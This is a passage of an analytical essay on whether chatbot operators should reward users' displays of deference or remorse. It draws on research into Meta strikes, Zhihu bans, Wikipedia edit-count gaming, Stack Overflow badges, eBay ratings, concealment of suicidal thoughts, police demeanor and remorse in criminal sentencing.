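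Meta's figures are evidence of disagreement, which is only part of compliance theater. A user who says Meta misunderstood their post may still think the rule is reasonable. They may also post differently afterward, for example by avoiding a kind of joke that the filter wrongly flags. Meta would then record fewer violations, but the user would have given up harmless jokes.

Lessons can also teach people who did not know the rule, as nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they did not. A person who takes the lesson only to lose the strike may still learn what the rule prohibits, which would be improvement rather than gaming. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) reports that people who removed their first strike this way became less likely to violate that policy again. It also reports a 15% increase in people feeling that they better understood Meta's policies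 and enforcement.

Meta does not say whom it compared these people with. Those who choose a lesson may be more careful than those who ignore the notice. The creators in the first version also knew that they could not remove a second warning within the year, which gave them a reason to be careful even if they clicked through the lesson without reading it. Meta could separate these explanations by offering the lesson to a random half of eligible users, keeping the penalty for a second violation the same for both halves, and comparing their later violations.

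Teaching people the rules before they break any has better support. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which showing newcomers a community's rules raised compliance by more than 8% and participation by 70%. The newcomers had no penalty to lift, so they had less reason to perform deference.

The case for lessons is weaker for chatbots, since a fraudster already knows that phishing is forbidden. A lesson might help someone who did not realize a request was dangerous, but the operator could not identify that person by checking who finished the lesson.

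### After a ban on Zhihu

On Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, a ban can last from one day to two weeks. Banned users can read but not post until the ban ends. Researchers can use these bans, like the restrictions that AI companies lift after a quiet period, to test whether waiting changes how people behave.

In *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how users behaved before and after a ban. Their data covered 34,258 active users between September 2020 and January 2021, 7,376 of whom were banned at least once. After their first ban ended, users posted more answers than the researchers would have expected without the ban, but the answers were worse. They were shorter, more negative, less logically structured and less relevant to the questions. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to push back when someone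 takes away a freedom.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026), a summary of the research, puts it at about 12.7 more answers in the six weeks after the ban. The 2022 version of the study reported about 13% more answers. That would be a much smaller change, because the average active user posted fewer than four answers in six weeks. Both accounts report that people posted more and that quality fell, but they differ on whether the answers became more or less subjective.

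Any score that counts harmless messages, as Hu, Dong and Huang's does, would raise a user's standing as much for bad-tempered but permitted posts as for helpful ones. But penalizing bad temper could also be a mistake, since a ban can make people angry whether or not they plan to break another rule.

By contrast, users with recognition from the site, such as a badge or highlighted answers, posted less after a ban, and their posts were better and more appropriate. The Mitch Daniels School of Management summary suggests that they took the ban as "tough love" because they felt part of the group. They may also have had more to lose by breaking the rules. The 2022 paper predicted a weaker reaction from highly engaged users for this reason, and found that they did not increase their posting.

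On either explanation, existing standing was associated with better behavior after a penalty. But Zhihu did not assign recognition at random, and people who write good answers might have responded well without a badge. They also earned their recognition by doing something useful, so the result gives no reason to expect the same response from people who earn standing by saying thanks.

Averages can hide a small group that reacts badly. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) examined the effects of Reddit closing more than 2,000 communities. Of the affected users, 15.6% left Reddit, and the average toxicity of those who stayed fell by 4.1%. Yet about 5% of all affected users became much more toxic.

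The summary of the Zhihu research recommends offering recognition more widely, so that more users feel they belong. This might help, but easier recognition could also attract people who want its privileges and have little interest in the site, a problem Wikipedia has had for years.

### Padding edit counts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia allows only experienced accounts to edit about 11,400 of its pages, including many on bitterly disputed subjects. An account gains this status, called *extended confirmed*, automatically once it is 30 days old and has made 500 edits. Because the software counts edits regardless of their quality, people can qualify by making hundreds of trivial changes, such as adjusting formatting, or by running a script. Some people who do this are banned users who have come back under a new name.

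Volunteers looked for these accounts by measuring how quickly each extended confirmed account had qualified. They published the results in *Extended confirmed definition* (2025), a Wikipedia request for comment, where editors debate a rule change. Administrators had blocked about 13% of all extended confirmed accounts, but more than a third of those that qualified as soon as the 30-day minimum had passed. About 10% of the blocked accounts had qualified that fast, compared with 2.5% of the unblocked ones.

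Speed was therefore informative, even though the edit count was not. But a rule against speed would also have penalized the nearly two thirds of fast accounts that had no block. Some of the difference may also be because administrators look more closely at accounts that gain the permission quickly.

A chatbot's operator could use the same clue. A user who sends 18 pleasantries in a minute looks different from one who asks 18 ordinary questions over a month, although a simple count gives them the same score. The clue would stop working once users learned to slow down. One Wikipedia editor pointed out that 500 edits spread over 90 days is only about one every four hours.

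Wikipedia can revoke an editing permission from people who game the edit count required to get it. *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* describes an editor who lost the permission and could ask for it back after making 500 "substantive" edits, with an administrator deciding whether they were good enough. Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log (2025) records a similar decision from January 2025, which required the new edits to be outside the disputed topic. In these cases an administrator judges the edits rather than just counting them, but only after someone has been caught. Checking 500 edits for every new editor would take volunteers far longer.

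The request for comment proposed raising the waiting period from 30 to 90 days for everyone. Its supporters argued that this would hardly affect honest editors, because most take a year or more to reach 500 edits anyway. The proposer estimated that it would delay 36% of the bad actors. On a chatbot, a longer wait would also delay honest users with urgent questions.

Opponents replied that anyone willing to make 500 edits and wait a month would also wait three months. They also worried that a longer wait could help banned users escape detection by outlasting the evidence. Wikipedia's investigators link accounts to banned users through technical data such as internet addresses, which the site normally deletes after 90 days. Anyone designing a slow standing score would have to consider the same conflict between waiting periods and limits on how long the company keeps data.

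Other editors preferred to raise the required number of edits, so that Wikipedia would at least get more work from people before blocking them. One called this a "pay-to-play scheme that benefits Wikipedia". But the proposer estimated that requiring 1,000 edits would exclude about a third of the good editors who had reached 500, while someone using a script would only have to run it longer. Chatbot developers have even less reason to raise such a requirement, because another 500 thank-you messages would benefit nobody.

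### Votes and badges on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, awards badges for reaching set amounts of activity. The Electorate badge requires casting 600 votes on questions, which must make up a large enough share of the user's total votes. The Civic Duty badge requires casting 300 votes of any kind. Users can see how many more votes they need.

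In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) aligned Stack Overflow users' records by the day each user earned a badge. Voting rose in the days before, then dropped almost immediately to near its earlier level. Before earning the Electorate badge, which required 600 votes on questions, users also voted less on answers, which suggests that they were shifting their effort to question votes. The site's operators got the extra votes they wanted, but the study did not test whether users read the questions as carefully while trying to reach 600.

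Some of this increase may be an illusion. Suppose someone votes ten times on one day in five and never on the other days, for an average of two votes a day. Their 600th vote, which earns the badge, has to fall on a day when they vote, so the record will show ten votes on that day even if they have never heard of the badge. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) proves that lining up records by badge day can create this kind of increase.

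They then fitted a model that allows for this to data on 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge. About 20% increased their voting sharply as they approached it, while more than 40% did not change their behavior. Most of those who had responded to the badge almost stopped voting once they had it. Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, also found that the effect depended on the type of user, and that some major contributors ignored badges.

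If chatbot users behaved similarly, most might ignore a standing score and a minority would work to raise it. As in the example of 1,000 refused users, that minority could ruin the signal if it included enough of the people who mean harm. If users suddenly stopped deferring after the reward, that would help identify who had been performing, but by then the chatbot would have given them the dangerous answer.

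Anderson and colleagues also used their model to work out where a site should set its badge thresholds, and the best level was often surprisingly high. In one case, a user who would have taken only about five of the rewarded actions without a badge was most productive when the badge required 75. They found that two badges for the same activity work better when spaced well apart. This advice is useful to a site that wants more votes, but applying it to a standing score would produce more displays of deference, which isn't the score's purpose.

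Reputation points encourage more serious cheating because they bring privileges, including some moderator tools. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from discussions about voting rings and found six kinds of manipulation. In the most common, a group of friends, or one person with several accounts, asks easy questions, answers them and votes for the answers. In another, people make pointless changes to other users' posts, because each accepted edit earns two points. Each rejected edit loses two, so they gain points overall as long as more than half of their edits are accepted.

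One badge rewards a highly rated answer to a very badly rated question. It was supposed to recognize people who rescue poor questions, but it gave some users a reason to create them. A group can earn the badge by having one member post a question, others vote it down, and another post an answer for the rest to vote up.

The researchers wrote one program to find small, isolated groups whose members mostly answered each other, and another to find sudden jumps in a user's points. Stack Overflow had already taken points away from around 60–80% of the users these programs flagged. The rest might be cheats the site had missed or innocent people with unusual records. Moderators also deleted some accounts and warned users who had made real contributions.

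These measures are enforcement rather than redesign, and they had limited effect. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that many suspicious users were still active after losing points several times, and that the site often penalized only some members of a group. The site could at least look for groups in its records of who voted for whom, but a user can thank a chatbot without an accomplice, so there is no group to find.

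### Fear of bad ratings on eBay

Until 2007, eBay asked the buyer and the seller to rate each other after a sale and published each rating as soon as it came in. Buyers paid before the goods arrived, so they mainly needed to know which sellers were dishonest. But because a buyer who gave a seller a bad rating could get one in return, many buyers left no rating or a positive one.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) found evidence in the timing of ratings from about 700,000 sales that sellers were responding to the ratings buyers gave them. In more than 85% of cases where both sides gave a neutral or negative rating, or one they later withdrew, the seller had rated second. Sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day, while those responding to a positive rating took about three days. The two ratings also matched much more closely when the seller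 rated second.

Retaliation appeared in fewer than 1.2% of the sales in which both sides left a rating, but the threat of it probably affected many more. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of sales, but in their sample from the American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn. Across the countries they studied, two thirds of rated users had a perfect record.

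Experiments in laboratory markets tested two remedies. One hid the two ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. The other kept the open ratings but added a second rating that only buyers could give. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old system and about an 80% chance under either remedy. Only the second rating led to a statistically clear improvement in the quality sellers delivered.

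The programming marketplace RentACoder tried hiding ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that people had stopped copying each other or retaliating. But programmers also received fewer ratings, perhaps because giving a good one no longer prompted the other side to do the same.

eBay chose the extra rating in 2007. Buyers could now score sellers from 1 to 5 on matters such as the accuracy of the description, and sellers saw only averages, after at least ten ratings. Because the old open rating remained, researchers could compare what the same buyer said about the same sale in public and in private.

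About 15% of the buyers who privately gave a seller the lowest score still gave a positive public rating, as did 30% of those whose private scores averaged 2. Some may have misread the scale, but they also had good reason to be polite. Sellers retaliated 46.8% of the time when a buyer gave the lowest private score and a negative public rating, compared with 0.4% of the time when the public rating was positive.

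These buyers resemble chatbot users who politely accept a refusal they think is wrong because contesting it might count against them. An operator could avoid this by collecting complaints about refusals but keeping them out of the standing score. Users would have to believe this. eBay dealt with a similar worry by telling buyers on the rating page that nobody could see the individual scores they gave. The operator would learn more about its mistakes, but fraudsters would also complain, so it would still have to check which refusals were wrong.

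The public ratings hardly changed after the redesign. eBay had given buyers a safer way to be honest, but they still had a reason to be polite in public. In 2008, it also stopped sellers from giving buyers neutral or negative ratings.

eBay had also let a buyer and a seller agree to withdraw their ratings of each other, which gave retaliation another use. A seller who answered a bad rating with one of their own could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. In *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015), the researchers tested the idea of letting traders withdraw bad ratings after the other side had made good. The option was supposed to settle disputes, but in laboratory markets it led people to distort their ratings strategically and made them less trusting and less trustworthy. The damage was smaller when buyers refused to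 play along, even when being honest cost them money.

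## Evidence from medical care, policing and sentencing

eBay buyers often gave polite ratings because an honest one could bring a bad rating in return. Patients with suicidal thoughts may have much more to lose by being honest, since a clinician who hears about those thoughts can sometimes have them hospitalized against their will. Clinicians, police officers and judges were reacting to cooperation, respect and remorse long before chatbots existed, and researchers have studied the results.

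### Patients who hide suicidal thoughts

In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalization, which they thought could follow from admitting even mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or better controlled. Shame and embarrassment also mattered, but less.

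*Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) reports similar answers from 107 clients, many of whom wanted their therapist to explain how likely hospitalization was. The sample included too few men and members of minorities, and its mix of mild and severe risk is unknown. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which 31% of 547 therapy clients said they had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts.

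Fear of consequences is not always the main reason patients withhold information from clinicians. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had had suicidal thoughts. The share who had hidden them from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States, and the most common reasons concerned painful inner experiences. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two American surveys in which about 37% of people with suicidal thoughts had withheld them. Embarrassment was the most common reason people gave for withholding any of four serious problems, including abuse and depression.

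Users would therefore still withhold some things out of shame, even from a chatbot that attached no penalty to honesty. Its designers can't do much about shame, but they can control the penalty. Under Ellis's proposal, a user's standing falls when they escalate as if in crisis and rises when they try the coping exercises. A distressed user who knew this would have a reason to hide the crisis and do the exercises.

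Some patients describe doing something similar in therapy. Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, analyzed 98 popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors. Of the 90 that gave a reason, 31 presented honesty as something that gets punished, usually with a hospital stay. Nine described faking improvement that therapists took for progress. One person who had done this wrote of hoping the therapist "would see right through me", which shows that somebody who performs recovery may badly want help. The videos can't show how common this is, because the researchers found them by searching for phrases such as "lying to my therapist".

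People can hide danger by cooperating, just as they can through what they say. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a theoretical paper, points out that patients may stay in treatment and complete a safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a crisis) while withholding their suicidal intent. Ellis would count much the same behavior as evidence that a user was open to calming down.

### How much a denial is worth

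*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the hospital records of 76 patients who died by suicide in the hospital or soon after leaving it. The records included what 50 of them had last said about suicidal thoughts, and 39 of those 50 (78%) had denied having any. Twenty-one of the 76 had a current agreement with staff not to harm themselves. At least a third of the patients were on leave, newly discharged or under no special precautions, so staff presumably did not think they were in immediate danger.

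Busch and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study doesn't show whether a denial of suicidal thoughts should raise or lower a patient's estimated risk. Most patients who survive may deny such thoughts too. If 90% of survivors did, a denial would lower the estimate by about 13%. If 78% did, a denial would make no difference, and if 60% did, it would raise the estimate by about 30%. Busch and colleagues also cite an earlier follow-up of 954 patients, in which suicidal thoughts did not help identify the people who died within a year. They conclude that a denial alone is not a reliable way to judge risk.

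A denial can also be true when the patient makes it. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes interviews with 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of denying suicidal thoughts at a clinic. Some had feared that the clinician would overreact. For others, the thoughts were new and began after they used alcohol or drugs. Even perfect lie detection would not have identified this second group. Ellis already wants recent distress to count for more than old distress, and these cases suggest that evidence of calm should also expire quickly.

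The records of 79% of the 76 patients described severe anxiety or agitation in their last week, including signs hospital staff could see, such as restlessness. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show how well agitation predicts suicide. But agitation may be harder for a patient to hide than a thought, and a chatbot could detect it only if it affected what the person typed.

People may disclose suicidal thoughts more readily in text than in speech. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. They may find it easier to type such things than to say them, or they may expect less to happen as a result. If the second explanation is right, people could become less open with a chatbot that lowered their standing for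 honesty. OpenAI's safety summaries may already give some users a reason to hold back, although the summaries offer no reward for seeming well.

A chatbot can't commit anyone to a hospital, so most users have less reason to deceive it than patients have to deceive a psychiatrist. A user in crisis who wants a dangerous answer is an exception, because deceiving the chatbot could get them that answer. A system that loosened its restrictions after a reassuring message from that user would be relying on the kind of statement that Busch and colleagues found in 39 of 50 records.

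### Whether help works under pressure

Users who try a coping exercise or see a therapist only to regain standing might still get better, and then their behavior would be improvement rather than gaming. The closest evidence comes from people courts have pushed into treatment for drug or alcohol problems. *Mandatory treatment for methamphetamine use in Australia* distinguishes involuntary treatment, in which the person has no say, from coerced treatment, in which they choose between treatment and a penalty. A standing score that rewarded treatment would be a very mild form of coerced treatment.

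Campbell, Cowie and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders*, found 11 studies of how such orders affect health. The studies had 4,643 participants and all concerned drug and alcohol courts in high-income countries. They showed no clear difference in depression between people under treatment orders and the comparison groups. They also showed no clear difference in positive drug tests, but that result came from a study of only ten people. None of the studies reported on quality of life or functioning. Campbell and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, so it can't show whether the orders work.

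*Mandatory substance use treatment for justice-involved persons in Germany* summarizes an older review that found nine studies with conflicting results. Three reported no difference in substance use, two had good results, two found more reoffending, and two had unclear results and no control group. Pasareanu, Vederhus and colleagues (2016), in *Improved drug-use patterns at 6 months post-discharge*, followed 137 voluntary and 65 compulsory patients in Norway and reported improvement six months after they left the hospital. The study had no untreated group, so some of these patients might have improved anyway.

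Studies like these can't easily separate people who accept treatment because of pressure from people who want it. *Providing substance use disorder treatment in correctional settings* notes that a prisoner may be ordered into treatment and also want it. It says the common claim that coerced patients do as well as voluntary ones is an oversimplification, partly because researchers use words such as "coerced" and "mandated" for very different situations.

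The evidence is therefore too weak to justify either dismissing help that people accept for the wrong reasons or rewarding it on the assumption that it works. The evidence is even weaker for chatbots, which can't check whether users are in therapy and so might only give them a reason to lie about it. Drug courts, by contrast, can check attendance and order drug tests, so the people they pressure usually get at least some treatment.

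A designer could avoid the problem by offering everyone the same help and not counting its use toward their score. Some users would ignore it, but those who opened it would have no reason to pretend. To find out whether a reward was worth the added pretense, the operator could offer one to a random group of consenting users and ask everyone the same questions about their health some months later. The answers would not affect anyone's standing.

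### Respect and the risk of arrest

Goffman thought people owe each other deference in everyday life. In *A Theory of Deference Exchange in Police-Civilian Encounters* (1975), the sociologists Richard Sykes and John Clark argued that civilians are expected to show police officers more deference than they get back, because of the officers' authority. Officers may interpret a lack of deference as a refusal to accept the obligations everyone has toward the law. Civilians from an ethnic minority may interpret an officer's lack of deference as prejudice, even when the officer treats everyone that way.

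Researchers long believed that officers were more likely to arrest a rude suspect than a polite one who had done the same thing, as we would expect if officers punish a lack of deference. Klinger (1994), in *Demeanor or Crime?*, objected that many of their studies had counted criminal acts as hostile behavior and had not adequately controlled for the crimes suspects committed.

Police could arrest hostile suspects far more often than polite ones even if rudeness made no difference, because some hostile suspects also attack officers. Suppose police meet 100 hostile suspects, of whom 30 attack an officer and 70 are merely rude. If police arrest all the attackers and 10% of everyone else, including polite suspects, they arrest 37% of hostile suspects and 10% of polite ones.

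Klinger analyzed 245 disputes that observers saw while riding with police in Dade County, Florida, in 1985 and 1986. With stricter controls for crime, hostility that broke no law did not by itself make arrest more likely.

Other researchers reanalyzed their own data. Lundman (1994), in a reply also called *Demeanor or Crime?*, counted only what suspects had said and found that the effect depended on how the researcher measured demeanor. Worden and Shepard (1996), in *Demeanor, Crime, and Police Behavior*, used observations from 24 police departments and found that disrespect did make arrest more likely. Klinger (1996), in *More on Demeanor and Arrest in Dade County*, found an effect only for extreme hostility, and it disappeared when he removed one case.

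These studies can't fully settle the dispute because nobody assigned the suspects to be polite or rude. The order of events can also be unclear, since a person may start swearing because an officer has decided to arrest them. *Suspect disrespect toward the police* found that greater use of force by officers can provoke disrespect. Flat refusals annoy people more than gentle ones, so a chatbot user's curt reply may likewise reflect the refusal more than the user.

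Demeanor probably affects officers' decisions less than the seriousness of the offense, the evidence and the victim's wishes, which the National Academies' *Explaining Police Behavior* concludes matter most. In one study it cites, police made an arrest in 46.6% of cases when the victim asked for one and in 6.6% when the victim asked them not to.

Chatbot researchers could avoid much of this dispute because transcripts record exactly what each side wrote and in what order, and scripted conversations can vary the user's tone alone. They would also have to separate insults from further violations to address Klinger's objection. A user who writes "you're useless, now give me the phishing email" has repeated a forbidden request as well as being rude. If a score also lowered users' standing for writing only "you're useless", it could make rude users seem dangerous when only the repeated requests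 were.

An officer facing an angry stranger may have to decide within seconds whether the person will turn violent, and a hostile manner could be a reasonable clue. A rude user poses no physical danger to a chatbot, so treating rudeness as a threat is harder to justify. The arrest studies also test only whether respect changes what officers do. Before rewarding respect, a designer would need to know whether respectful suspects are less likely to be guilty, which the studies don't measure.

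### What a guilty plea earns

Federal courts in the United States have a written rule for rewarding contrition. Under section 3E1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines, a judge lowers the offense level, a measure of how serious the crime was, by two if the defendant clearly accepts responsibility. For crimes at level 16 or above, the judge can take off a third level if the defendant agreed to plead guilty early enough to save the government from preparing for trial and the prosecutor requests the reduction. Judges must consider the guidelines but don't have to follow them.

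The table shows the recommended range for a defendant at level 20 with little or no criminal record.

| Reduction | Offense level | Recommended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 33–41 months |
| Two levels | 18 | 27–33 months |
| Three levels | 17 | 24–30 months |

The third level openly rewards defendants for saving the government work. The first two are supposed to reflect the defendant's attitude, but they also depend heavily on a plea. The guidelines' commentary treats pleading guilty before trial and truthfully admitting the crime as significant evidence of acceptance of responsibility. Defendants who deny the facts at trial and express remorse only after losing normally don't qualify. Some who go to trial can still qualify, such as those who do so only to challenge whether the law is constitutional. In *Remorse, Cooperation, and "Acceptance of Responsibility"* (1997), the legal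 scholar Michael O'Hear argues that the rule mixes two aims, rewarding remorse and rewarding cooperation.

In recent years, around 97% of people sentenced in federal courts have pleaded guilty, and the great majority of them get the sentence reduction for accepting responsibility. The reduction therefore does little to distinguish defendants who feel remorse from those who just want a shorter sentence. Pleading guilty is a bigger sacrifice than saying thank you, because the defendant gives up the chance of an acquittal. People with a good chance of winning give up more, so a plea may be some evidence of guilt. It is much weaker evidence of remorse, since guilty people who feel none have the same reason to plead.

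Innocent people can have that reason too. At the low end of each range, the defendant in the table faces 33 months after losing at trial and 24 months after an early plea. Pleading guilty therefore reduces expected prison time if the chance of conviction is above 73%. If only the length of the sentence mattered, an innocent defendant who thought the jury was 80% likely to convict would do better to admit the crime.

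The same pressure can continue in prison. Daniel Medwed argues in *The Innocent Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) that parole boards expect prisoners to admit their crimes, so those who truthfully say they are innocent may stay in prison longer. Wrongly refused chatbot users face a much smaller version of this choice if their standing rises when they accept a refusal and falls when they contest it. Unlike a user judged by hidden rules, a defendant at least has a lawyer, knows the charge, and can read the rule that rewards a plea.

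The commentary also lets judges consider what defendants have done, such as repaying victims before a court orders it, surrendering voluntarily or entering treatment. These actions are harder to fake than an apology, and some of them help people even if the defendant's motive is selfish. A chatbot has few comparable actions to consider, since a user who has only asked for a phishing email usually has no victim to repay.

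### Whether anyone can recognize remorse

Judges usually decide whether a defendant is sorry by watching and listening to them. The guidelines' commentary says this puts the sentencing judge in a unique position to evaluate acceptance of responsibility, and that appeal courts should give the judge's view great weight. Research gives little support for this confidence in judges' assessments.

For *So You're Sorry?* (2014), Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues interviewed 23 Connecticut judges about how they recognize remorse. Behavior that suggested remorse to some judges suggested a lack of it to others. At least some of them must therefore have been misreading defendants, and a defendant's sentence could depend on which judge heard the case.

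Genuine and faked remorse may really differ. In *Crocodile Tears* (2012), Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues filmed 31 people describing real wrongs they had committed, with either genuine or faked remorse. Those faking it showed a wider range of emotions and hesitated more when they spoke. But the researchers found this by analyzing the recordings frame by frame, which a judge can't do in a courtroom. Neither clue would appear in a typed message, because the reader can't see the writer's face and the writer can delete any hesitation before sending.

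*Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), a review of the research by the legal scholar Susan Bandes, finds no evidence that people can accurately judge remorse in a courtroom, and some evidence that race distorts their judgments. This is a problem for Ellis's proposal to have human staff interview users who appeal, partly to pick up cues that text leaves out. If experienced judges can't reliably recognize sincerity in person, there is little reason to expect that the staff could. The interviews could still help correct mistakes if staff asked what the user needed the answer for.

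A text-only system doesn't receive information about a user's skin color or a face that happens to look cold, which might remove some bias. It still receives the user's spelling, dialect and fluency, although users can now have another chatbot make their writing fluent.

### Whether remorse predicts better behavior

Even a perfect test for remorse would help a safety system only if people who feel remorse behave better afterward. *The Characteristics of Persistent Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2005) combined 82 studies of reoffending. It found that denying the crime, lacking empathy for the victim and saying one was motivated for treatment had little or no relationship with later sexual or violent crime. Parole boards hear about similar things when they ask whether someone is sorry. The finding covers only sexual offenders and may not hold for fraud or other kinds of violence.

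June Tangney and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), a study of 476 people in an American jail. Those more prone to guilt about specific acts, as measured by a questionnaire, were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. Shame, which is feeling bad about oneself rather than about an act, had mixed effects. It led some people to blame others, and those who did were more likely to reoffend.

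The two results may be compatible. Tangney and colleagues measured prisoners' general tendency to feel guilt for research purposes, so the prisoners could not shorten their sentences by seeming sorry. Many of the statements in Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's studies came from people in treatment or under supervision, who might have had a reason to say what was expected of them. Guilt could therefore predict behavior even if displays of guilt to people with power over one's case do not. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

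By Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, an apology to a chatbot could be more natural than one to a judge, because people have less reason to perform for a slightly more open chatbot than for nine fewer months in prison. But the users with the most to gain would still perform, and an apology for asking a question may have little to do with guilt, since someone who asked for a good reason has nothing to feel guilty about.
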